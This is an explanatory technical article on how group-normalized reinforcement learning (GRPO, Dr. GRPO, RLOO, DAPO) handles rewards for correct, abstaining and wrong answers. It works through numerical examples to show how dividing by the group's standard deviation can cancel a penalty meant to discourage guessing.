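# Rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong answers under group-normalized reinforcement learning (GRPO)

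## What are the three rewards, and how does GRPO turn them into updates?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and updating it to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Here, the model answers questions with known solutions, and an automatic checker scores each response, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Some training schemes instead use three levels, deducting points for a wrong answer and scoring "I don't know" between a wrong answer and a correct one. This favours abstaining (declining to answer) on questions the model would probably get wrong.

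What the model learns from those scores depends on the algorithm that turns them into updates. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes it as the workhorse of this kind of training. GRPO samples several responses to one question, compares their rewards and usually divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. That division can change how strongly the update discourages a wrong answer relative to an abstention. Most experiments that combine these rewards with GRPO use small open models, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the largest systems.

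### Why guessing is free under binary grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns 0. If a guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average. This gives the model a slight incentive to guess, since a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining.

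Kalai and colleagues prove in general that abstaining is never the best choice under a 0–1 grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which responses the grader will accept. Every abstention gets a zero, but the grader accepts at least one response, so some response always has a positive chance of scoring.

Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. Two models can both answer 60 of the questions reliably, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in ten chance of being right. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while the model that guesses ranks higher, with an average of 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades against a rubric and an abstention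 can earn partial credit. They mainly criticize evaluations, but a training reward with the same two levels also favors guessing, and training uses that reward to update the model's parameters directly.

### The ternary reward and Chow's rule

A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. With λ = 1, the abstaining model in the example above still scores 60 points, while the guessing model drops to 60 + 4 − 36 = 28.

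The size of the penalty fixes how sure a model should be before it answers. Write q for the success rate, the probability that an answer to a given question is correct, given that the model answers. The expected reward for answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays on average when (1 + λ)q is larger than λ, which means when q exceeds

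t* = λ/(1 + λ).

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits this threshold to Chow (1970) and calls it Chow's rule. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.8 for a penalty of 4, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 0, the threshold is 0 and the grading is binary.

Equivalently, for a given success rate q, answering is better than abstaining when λ is below q/(1 − q), the odds of being right. A model that gets a question right three times in four has odds of 3, so it should answer under a penalty of 1 and abstain under a penalty of 4. A model with a success rate of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, so it should abstain under any penalty above 0.25. This form is useful for training because λ is usually fixed while q varies widely from question to question.

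Kalai and colleagues start from a desired threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same relation solved for λ. (Their printed example pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The zero point of the scale is also a convention. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. An exam that deducts marks for errors can therefore set the same incentives as one that gives partial credit for blanks. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

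Those exams state the penalty in the instructions, and Kalai and colleagues want language-model tests to state a confidence target in each question. One model could then be best at every threshold, since each question would specify which one applied. Much of the training work instead fixes a single λ in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each λ gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage (the share of questions the model answers). It compares two schemes on this point. TruthRL uses λ = 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

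Chow's rule describes the best policy for someone who already knows q, but a model in training isn't given q. Anything it learns about the threshold has to come from the checker's scores on its responses.

### From rewards to updates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a question. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. In policy-gradient training, the model samples a response, the checker scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to change the response's probability. A number called the advantage sets the direction and size of the adjustment. The response becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

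Using the raw reward as the advantage makes learning noisy. On an easy question, nearly every response gets +1, so the raw reward would raise the probability of all of them without distinguishing typical responses from unusually good ones. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's usual reward on that question, so that a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the baseline. Bay and Yearick note that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction.

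For the ternary reward, that average direction is the right one, at least for each question taken by itself. Let h be the answer rate, the probability that the model answers the question at all. Its average reward is

h × ((1 + λ)q − λ),

since abstentions contribute nothing. If q is above t*, the bracket is positive and a higher answer rate earns more; if q is below t*, a lower answer rate does. A method that climbs the average reward thus pushes the answer rate in the direction of Chow's rule. Under binary grading the average reward is h × q, which never falls as h rises, so the only pressure is towards answering.

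GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). As usually applied to language models, PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict how much reward the language model will collect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons to remove the value model. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. The reward also normally arrives only at the last token (word or word fragment) of a response, which makes it hard for the value model to learn accurate predictions at every earlier token.

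Instead of a value model, GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps three models in memory (the current model, a reference copy and the value model), while GRPO needs only the first two. However, GRPO requires extra sampling. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 responses for each question, and Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the conventional numbers.

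### The GRPO algorithm

For each question x, a GRPO update goes as follows.

1. The current model generates a group of G responses, y₁ to y_G. G is the group size.
2. The checker gives each response a reward rᵢ. For a ternary reward, the checker has to recognise an abstention as well as compare an answer with the solution.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rᵢ. The result is the mean-centred advantage.
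4. The program divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the standardized advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

5. The optimizer changes the parameters so that responses with positive Aᵢ become more probable and responses with negative Aᵢ less so, within limits set by clipping and a KL penalty.

Every token of a response gets the same Aᵢ. The quantity that the optimizer tries to increase, averaged over questions and groups, is

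(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here |yᵢ| is the length of the response in tokens, and wᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the group. This ratio starts at 1 and changes as the parameters change. Clipping limits it to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, it stops increasing once the ratio leaves this range in the direction that the advantage favours. Without such a limit, one lucky or unlucky batch could change the model a lot.

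The limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so rare behaviour grows slowly. *DAPO* (2025), a later training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives an example with the usual setting of ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the ratio is then exactly 1, and the *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update for each round of sampling.

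The KL penalty, −β KL(π ‖ π_ref), discourages the trained model π from drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. PPO for language models commonly includes this penalty in the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the objective separately, so the advantages depend only on the checker's scores.

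The factor 1/|yᵢ| spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, so each token of a short response gets a larger update than each token of a long one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this effect in mathematics training, where it favours short correct answers and penalizes long wrong ones less. The effect matters for abstention because a bare "I don't know" is about as short as a response can be. It would be weaker in models that reason at length before they abstain.

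Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to every reward, does not change the standardized advantages. Binary rewards of +1 and −1 therefore give the same advantages in GRPO as rewards of 1 and 0.

### One group of eight

Suppose the group size is eight and the penalty is 1. On a hard question, the model gives one correct answer, abstains twice and gives five wrong answers, so the rewards are one +1, two 0s and five −1s.

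The rewards add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5. The correct answer lies 1.5 above the mean, each abstention 0.5 above it and each wrong answer 0.5 below it. The squares of these eight differences add up to 2.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 4. Their average is 0.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.71. Dividing gives an advantage of 2.12 for the correct answer, 0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong answer. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by seven instead of eight. All the advantages then shrink by the same 6 or 7 percent.)

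An abstention has a reward of zero, but its advantage is positive because the average reward for this question is negative. The advantages of the two abstentions sum to +1.41, and those of the six answers sum to −1.41. The update makes the model less likely to answer this question, and more likely to give the correct response when it does answer.

Under the binary reward, one of the same eight responses earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65. The five wrong answers and the two abstentions all get −0.38, so the update pushes down the probability of an honest "I don't know" as strongly as that of a made-up answer.

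*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a group of two responses, one abstention and one wrong answer. The binary reward gives both the same score, so both advantages are zero and the update doesn't favor the abstention. The ternary reward scores the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, which become standardized advantages of +1 and −1. In the paper's training runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the binary reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while the ternary reward did not. The group of eight shows why the binary reward can reduce abstention, since abstentions lose probability along with wrong answers as soon as a group contains one correct answer.

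Under the ternary reward, whether an update encourages or discourages abstaining depends on the other responses in the group. If the example is reversed, with five correct answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.5 and the standard deviation is again 0.71. The advantage is then 0.71 for each correct answer, −0.71 for each abstention and −2.12 for the wrong answer. The reward for abstaining is still zero, but its advantage has changed from positive to negative.

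If a group contains c correct and w wrong answers, its mean reward is (c − λw)/G, and an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when that mean is below zero. This happens when the share of correct answers among those given, c/(c + w), is below λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's rule applied to the sample. Wei and colleagues use a rougher test, labeling a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. The first group of eight would get this label even though its abstentions gain probability. They found that abstention fell over training in the groups with that label, which may just mean that correct answers outnumbered wrong ones in most of them.

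Each group gives only a noisy estimate of q. With a success rate of 0.6 and a penalty of 1, for example, the model should answer. But if a group contains three answers and five abstentions, the wrong answers will outnumber the correct ones about 35 percent of the time, and the update from that group will favour abstaining. With mean-centred advantages, these errors average out over many groups. Dividing by the standard deviation, which differs from group to group, gives some groups more weight than others, so the average can settle on a threshold other than t*.

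### Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO

Several variants of GRPO change this step. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) doesn't divide by the standard deviation either, and uses the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses as each response's baseline. Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) brought it to language-model training. The advantages in Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor. If bᵢ is the mean of the other rewards, the group's rewards add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Bay and Yearick show that the mean-centred advantage is therefore (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8, which a small change in the learning rate would offset.

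Here are the advantages for the group with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers:

| Response | GRPO, binary reward | GRPO, ternary reward | Dr. GRPO, ternary reward | RLOO, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 2.65 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Abstention (2) | −0.38 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Wrong (5) | −0.38 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

Within this single group, the three ternary columns differ only by a constant factor. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters only across groups, because it scales each group by its own constant, while Dr. GRPO and RLOO scale every group by the same one.

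DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes which groups are used. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update beyond any KL penalty. DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. It also drops the KL penalty, as Dr. GRPO does. However, *DAPO* states its filter in terms of accuracy, discarding a question if all its sampled answers are correct or none are. This is equivalent to discarding zero-variance groups when the reward is binary, but not when it is ternary. A group of four abstentions and four wrong answers has an accuracy of zero, but its rewards differ, so its advantages are not zero. Anyone who combines the ternary reward with DAPO therefore has to filter on the rewards themselves to avoid discarding groups in which abstaining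 earned the highest reward.

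## What does dividing by the group's standard deviation do to the penalty for a wrong answer?

Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the standardized advantages unchanged. Rewards of +1, 0 and −4 therefore produce the same updates as 5, 4 and 0, or as 1, 0.8 and 0.

This leaves the developer only one number to choose, the confidence threshold t*, which is how far the abstention reward lies above the wrong-answer reward, as a fraction of the gap between the wrong-answer and correct-answer rewards. Raising λ increases this fraction, so the abstention reward moves relatively closer to the correct-answer reward.

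Adding a constant to every reward also leaves mean-centred advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards scales the advantages, like a change in the learning rate. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use the invariance to a constant to rewrite the ternary reward, adding λ to each outcome. Abstaining then earns a certain λ, while answering earns 1 + λ if correct and 0 if wrong. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer when its expected reward for doing so, q(1 + λ), is larger than λ.

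### Why rescaling can change the direction of learning

Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of any advantage. Abstaining still gains probability exactly when the penalty λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones. If λ is 4, for example, one wrong answer is enough to make abstaining gain probability in a group with three correct answers, but not in a group with five.

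Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each group counts. Under a binary reward, this affects the speed of learning on a question but not its direction. Bay and Yearick prove that when k of a group's G answers are correct, the update moves away from the wrong answers and toward the correct ones, with a size proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. Every group that produces an update pushes in this direction, so no choice of positive weights for the groups could reverse the average update.

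Under a ternary reward, some groups sampled from a question can push the model toward answering while others push it toward abstaining. If dividing by the standard deviation gives enough extra weight to groups with only correct answers and abstentions, the average across groups can favor answering even though answering loses points overall.

### The push without the division

A group's push toward answering is the sum of the advantages of all its answers, correct and wrong. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the abstentions' advantages have the same total with the opposite sign. If every response begins with the decision to answer or abstain, the push determines how the group's update changes the log-odds of answering.

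For mean-centred advantages, the expected push has a simple formula. Let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the expected reward for answering. For any one answer, each of the other G − 1 responses has an expected reward of hm, since it is an answer with probability h and otherwise earns 0. A mean-centred advantage is (G − 1)/G times the difference between a response's reward and the average of the others. The expected advantage of an answer is therefore

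((G − 1)/G) × (1 − h) × m.

A group contains Gh answers on average, which gives an expected push toward answering of

(G − 1) × h(1 − h) × [q − λ(1 − q)].

The bracket is the only factor that can be negative, and it is positive exactly when q exceeds t*, so the push follows Chow's rule at every answer rate and group size. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model answers half the time. It is zero when the model always answers or always abstains, because a group then has no mix of answers and abstentions to compare. Bottman and Oblomkov prove the formula for any choice between two options with different expected rewards. Che and colleagues derive the same expression, divided by G, for the ternary reward.

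A result from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict this. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, they show that mean-centred advantages under a binary reward are biased when one considers only groups with mixed results. The model rarely answers a hard question correctly, but a mixed group always contains at least one correct answer, so the group's mean is too high and the correct answer gets too little credit. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

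The formula above still gives the right direction for abstention despite this bias. The bias comes from leaving out groups whose rewards are all equal, and Yang and colleagues find that the average error over all groups is zero. The omitted groups add nothing to the push, so leaving them out multiplies its average by a positive constant and can't change its sign.

### How the penalty cancels

Now suppose the program divides, and a group contains only two different rewards. If k responses earn the higher reward, the standard deviation is the gap between the rewards times √(k(G − k))/G. The gap cancels, and the standardized advantages are

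+√((G − k)/k) for the higher reward and −√(k/(G − k)) for the lower one.

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the normalized advantages depend only on how many there are of each. In a group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, where abstaining scores 0, each abstention has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, whether the penalty is 0.1, 4 or 100. If the advantages were mean-centred but not divided by the standard deviation, raising the penalty from 4 to 100 would increase each abstention's advantage from 2.5 to 62.5.

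The penalty therefore affects standardized advantages only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Such groups become rare as the model abstains more. If the model's attempted answers are correct with probability 0.7 and each group has eight responses, about 70 percent of groups contain all three outcomes at an answer rate of 0.5. The share falls to 9 percent at an answer rate of 0.1 and 0.4 percent at 0.02.

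At very low answer rates, nearly every group that produces an update contains a single answer. At an answer rate of 0.02, for example, 85 percent of groups of eight have no answers, 14 percent have one, and only 1 percent have more. Putting k = 1 into the formula for a correct answer, and k = G − 1 for a wrong one, gives the lone answer an advantage of

+√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

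When one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the answer's expected advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), where q is the probability that it is correct. This is positive whenever q is above 1/2. Che and colleagues describe this as an effective penalty of 1, since 2q − 1 is also the expected reward for answering when the penalty λ is 1. A developer might set the penalty to 9 so that the model answers only when q is above 0.9, but in these groups the update gives correct and wrong answers advantages of equal size and opposite sign.

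Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001 and a penalty of 1 or more, this shrinks the lone answer's advantage in a group of eight by at most 0.03 percent.

Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold unchanged only when the penalty is 1. At q = 1/2, correct and wrong answers are equally likely, so every possible group is as likely as the same group with correct and wrong answers swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of the mean reward but doesn't change the standard deviation, so the pushes toward and away from answering cancel. The threshold is therefore 1/2 for any group size and answer rate.

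### A penalty of 4 in groups of eight

How much this matters at ordinary answer rates depends on the groups that contain correct, abstaining and wrong answers. Suppose the group size is eight, the penalty is 4 and the success rate on a question is 0.7. The success rate is below the threshold of 0.8, so the model should abstain. Answering earns 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average. These numbers are calculated from the GRPO formula, not taken from a paper or a training run.

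If a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's expected mean-centred advantage is 7/8 × (−0.5), or about −0.44, so the update correctly discourages answering. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantage +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, which averages to 0.4 × 2.65, or about +1.06. The update then encourages the model to answer, even though each attempt loses half a point on average.

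The expected push toward answering for each possible number of answers in the group is as follows.

| Answers in the group | Mean-centred push | Standardized push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | +1.06 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +0.71 |
| 3 | −0.94 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +0.18 |
| 5 | −0.94 | +0.05 |
| 6 | −0.75 | −0.004 |
| 7 | −0.44 | +0.006 |

The mean-centred push is always negative. The standardized push is clearly positive when few responses are answers and nearly zero when most are. Its average over groups is positive at every answer rate between 0 and 1, but very weak when the model almost always answers.

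The last row shows why even a group full of answers fails to discourage answering. It has seven answers and one abstention. If j of the answers are correct, the mean reward is (j − 4(7 − j))/8 = (5j − 28)/8. Subtracting this from the abstention's reward of 0 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of

A(j) = (28 − 5j)/√(112 + 160j − 25j²).

Its average is a binomial sum over the number of correct answers:

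Σⱼ C(7, j) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁷⁻ʲ × A(j), for j from 0 to 7.

Here C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the seven answers are correct. The terms are:

| Correct answers, j | Probability | Standard deviation | Mean-centred advantage of the abstention | Standardized advantage, A(j) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.2% | 0.33 | −0.88 | −2.65 | −0.218 |
| 6 | 24.7% | 1.64 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.038 |
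| 5 | 31.8% | 2.12 | +0.38 | +0.18 | +0.056 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 2.35 | +1.00 | +0.43 | +0.097 |
| 3 | 9.7% | 2.39 | +1.63 | +0.68 | +0.066 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.28 | +2.25 | +0.99 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.96 | +2.88 | +1.46 | +0.005 |
| 0 | 0.02% | 1.32 | +3.50 | +2.65 | +0.001 |

The contributions add up to about −0.006, while the mean-centred advantages in the fourth column average +0.44. In two thirds of the groups, at least two of the seven answers are wrong and abstaining was the better choice. These groups have standard deviations of around 2, so the division roughly halves the abstention's advantage. In the 8 percent of groups where all seven answers are correct, the rewards are so similar that the standard deviation is only 0.33, and the division triples the abstention's disadvantage. These groups cancel almost all of the incentive to abstain that comes from the others.

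For groups of eight and a penalty of 4, the effective penalty therefore ranges from 1 when answers are rare to about 2.3 (a threshold of about 0.70) when abstentions are rare. At high answer rates, larger groups come closer to the intended threshold, because many answers in a row without a mistake are very unlikely at a success rate of 0.7.

### Above and below an answer rate of 1/G

Che and colleagues analyze large groups as the answer rate falls and find two regimes. The boundary between them is near an answer rate of 1/G, where a group of G responses contains one answer on average.

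Well above the boundary, but with answers still a small minority, a group contains enough answers for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values. The mean is about hm. The standard deviation is about √(hM), where M = q + (1 − q)λ² is the average squared reward of an answer. The push per response is then approximately

m × √(h/M).

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of m, so the threshold stays at t*. But the penalty now appears in the denominator as well, so making it harsher soon has little further effect. Che and colleagues calculated this for a success rate of 0.3, a group size of 256 and an answer rate of 0.05. Raising λ from 1 to 50 about doubles the standardized push, from a coefficient of −0.378 to −0.788. Without the division, the corresponding coefficient goes from −0.40 to −34.7.

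The division also makes the push weaken more slowly as answers become rare. The push is proportional to √h with the division and to h without it, where h is the answer rate. Cutting h by a factor of 100 therefore weakens the push by a factor of 10 with the division and 100 without it. If answering loses points, the standardized update thus suppresses answers faster. Che and colleagues derive that the average loss per question shrinks like 1/t² over training time t with the standardized update and like 1/t with the mean-centred one. In a simulation with groups of 256, the measured exponents were −2.50 and −1.49, compared with the predicted −2 and −1. Che and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the finite length of the run, but the exponents differ by 1.01, close to the predicted difference of 1.

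Well below the boundary, groups contain at most one answer, and the push per response is

h × (2q − 1) × √(G − 1).

When answers are rare, the penalty no longer affects the update, and the threshold for answering is 1/2. For success rates between 1/2 and t*, the update encourages answering when answers are rare and discourages it when they are common. The answer rate settles at a stable point in between, which Che and colleagues place at some multiple of 1/G, where G is the group size. For a model that learns each question separately, they predict an answer rate of 0 for success rates below 1/2, about 1/G between 1/2 and t*, and 1 above t*. In the middle range, the answer rate depends mainly on the group size and little on the penalty.

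In a group of 64, a stable point near 1/64 means that the model still abstains more than 95 percent of the time. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, it abstains every time. The effect is therefore weaker than learning to answer everything above 1/2.

But the prediction assumes a wide range between 1/G and 1, and the range is narrow for a group of eight. The table below gives the same kind of direct calculation as before for a group of eight and a penalty of 4, holding the success rate fixed and treating the question by itself.

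| Success rate | Expected reward for answering | Answer rate, mean-centred | Answer rate, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2.00 | falls toward 0 | falls toward 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.00 | falls toward 0 | settles near 0.23 |
| 0.65 | −0.75 | falls toward 0 | settles near 0.41 |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | falls toward 0 | rises toward 1 |
| 0.85 | +0.25 | rises toward 1 | rises toward 1 |

In small groups, the stable point rises quickly with the success rate and reaches 1 well before t*. The model ends up always answering questions with success rates between about 0.7 and 0.8, despite the penalty. This error is worse than the large-group analysis suggests, and groups this small are common.

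For penalties below 1, dividing by the standard deviation can instead discourage answers the model should give. A penalty of 0.25 sets the threshold at 0.2, so a model with a success rate of 0.4 should answer. But if only one response in a group of eight answers and the rest abstain, that answer has an expected advantage of −0.2 × √7, or −0.53, because the effective penalty is still 1. Multiplying the rewards by −4 turns +1, 0 and −0.25 into −4, 0 and +1, so this case is the 0.60 row of the table with right and wrong exchanged and the direction of every update reversed. The stable point at 0.23 therefore becomes unstable. A model that starts out answering the question more often than that moves toward always answering, while one that starts out answering less often learns to abstain even though it should answer.

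### Tests on a frozen model

Che and colleagues checked these formulas in two ways, first by enumerating every possible group outcome. Below the boundary, the push divided by h matched (2q − 1)√(G − 1) to three decimals for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. This confirms the algebra, but the enumeration relies on the same assumptions as the formulas.

The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trivia questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. Che and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained only a small head with four parameters. For each question, the head takes the difference between the model's scores for a symbol that means "answer" and one that means "abstain". It converts this difference into a probability of answering. The rewards came from answers that the model had generated and a program had graded beforehand. The researchers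 could therefore set the answer rate directly, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and measure the push at each point. They repeated this for group sizes of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

On logarithmic axes, a push proportional to √h has a slope of 0.5 and a push proportional to h has a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.507 for standardized advantages above the boundary and 0.951 for mean-centred ones. Increasing the group size G from 64 to 256 moved the boundary by a factor of 3.79, close to the factor of 4 expected if it scales as 1/G. Below the boundary, the pushes at penalties of λ = 9 and λ = 4 differed by no more than the stated tolerance of about 25 percent.

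These results show that the formulas hold for the uneven success rates of a real model on real questions. They don't show a language model learning a threshold of 1/2, since only the head changed. The group sizes were also much larger than usual, and the analysis leaves out clipping and length normalization. Che and colleagues also trained full models, which stopped answering questions they could solve. Dividing by the standard deviation can't have caused this, because those models were trained with the undivided RLOO advantage.

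### When success rates differ between questions

The analysis so far has used the success rate on a single question. But an update from one question can also make the model more or less likely to answer all the others instead of abstaining. This general tendency to answer depends on the sum of those effects over the whole training set.

Without the division, the push is linear in q, so if the answer rate is the same on every question, only the average success rate matters. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the spread of success rates matter too. For example, two training sets can both have an average success rate of 0.7 and a penalty of 4. In the first, the model has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question. In the second, it always gets the same 70 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong. Without the division, the push is the same in both and favors abstaining.

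In the second set, no group contains both correct and wrong answers. Every group that produces an update has just two reward levels, one of them the abstention reward, so the penalty cancels at every answer rate. A group of eight with k answers pushes the model toward answering by √(k(8 − k)) on questions it knows, and away from answering by the same amount on the others. The model knows 70 percent of the questions, so the average push toward answering is +0.4 × √(k(8 − k)). With seven answers in the group, this is +1.06, compared with +0.006 for the first training set. These figures are also direct calculations. Real training sets lie between the two.

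Bottman and Oblomkov made this calculation for a measured set of success rates. Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model sees some facts and rules and has to say whether a given conclusion follows from them. If it doesn't follow, the model can still claim that it does, which always earns a reward of b because the reward doesn't depend on whether that claim is true. Or it can say that the conclusion doesn't follow and list everything that does, which earns r if a checker accepts the list and nothing otherwise. Claiming that the conclusion follows corresponds to abstaining, and attempting the list corresponds to answering.

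For each of 1,000 training problems where the conclusion did not follow, they sampled 16 responses from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small open model. The checker accepted 77.3 percent of the responses. Using each problem's success rate, they calculated the exact expected push in a group of eight by summing over all possible groups, then looked for the payoff ratio at which it changes sign.

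If p is the overall success rate, Chow's rule puts the change at pr/b = 1. With mean-centred advantages, the calculation gives 1.00 if the attempt rate is the same on every problem and 0.97 with the model's actual attempt rates. The second value is slightly lower because the factor h(1 − h) gives more weight to problems the model attempts only some of the time, and its success rate on those was slightly above average. With standardized advantages, the change comes at pr/b = 0.77, where r equals b. Bottman and Oblomkov found this both at the model's own rates and when it took the sure payment 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time.

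Their explanation is the same as for the group with seven correct answers above. When r is only slightly larger than b, the rewards differ very little within a group in which every attempt succeeds. Dividing by that small spread produces a large push toward attempting, and on this set of problems such groups outweigh all the others.

Under the ternary reward, r/b is (1 + λ)/λ. With an overall success rate of 0.773 and mean-centred advantages, the total push should begin to favor abstaining once the penalty λ exceeds about 3.4. With standardized advantages, no finite penalty would be large enough on a training set with this spread of success rates, at least at the rates examined. The push would favor abstaining only if r were smaller than b, and (1 + λ)/λ is always greater than 1.

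This applies only to the part of the update that all questions share. On a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong, the group's own update still favors the guaranteed reward. How much the shared part matters depends on how far an update on one question carries over to others, and Bottman and Oblomkov found that it carried over strongly. They compared gradients between problems where the honest answer was "does not follow" and problems where it was "follows". In this model, an update on "follows" problems moved the decision on "does not follow" problems about as much as an update on "does not follow" problems did, with a ratio of 1.03. For two models trained on a similar task with computer code, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.99. All of these models had been fine-tuned to state their verdict first, which may make the decision unusually easy to shift on all problems at once.

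Bottman and Oblomkov trained all their models with mean-centred advantages, and they describe the shifted threshold as an untested prediction. The arithmetic behind it is solid and agrees with a separate derivation by Che and colleagues. But success rates and answer rates also change during training, so the calculation gives the direction of the first training steps more reliably than where the model ends up.

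## What does the model learn from questions it always fails, and from groups with equal rewards?

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, with or without division by the standard deviation. Under the ternary reward, this happens when the responses are all correct, all wrong, or all abstentions.

### How often all the rewards are equal

A response is correct with probability hq, wrong with probability h(1 − q), and an abstention with probability 1 − h. The probabilities of the three zero-variance groups are therefore

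- all correct: (hq)ᴳ
- all wrong: (h(1 − q))ᴳ
- all abstaining: (1 − h)ᴳ

and their sum is the share of groups that teach the model nothing about the reward. Under a binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so the share is (hq)ᴳ + (1 − hq)ᴳ. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, derive this second formula for models that write code, with a single letter for the chance that a response is correct.

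For groups of eight, the formulas give the following.

| Answer rate h | Success rate q | All correct | All wrong | All abstaining | Equal rewards, ternary | Equal rewards, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 66% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0% | 66% | 0% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 69% |
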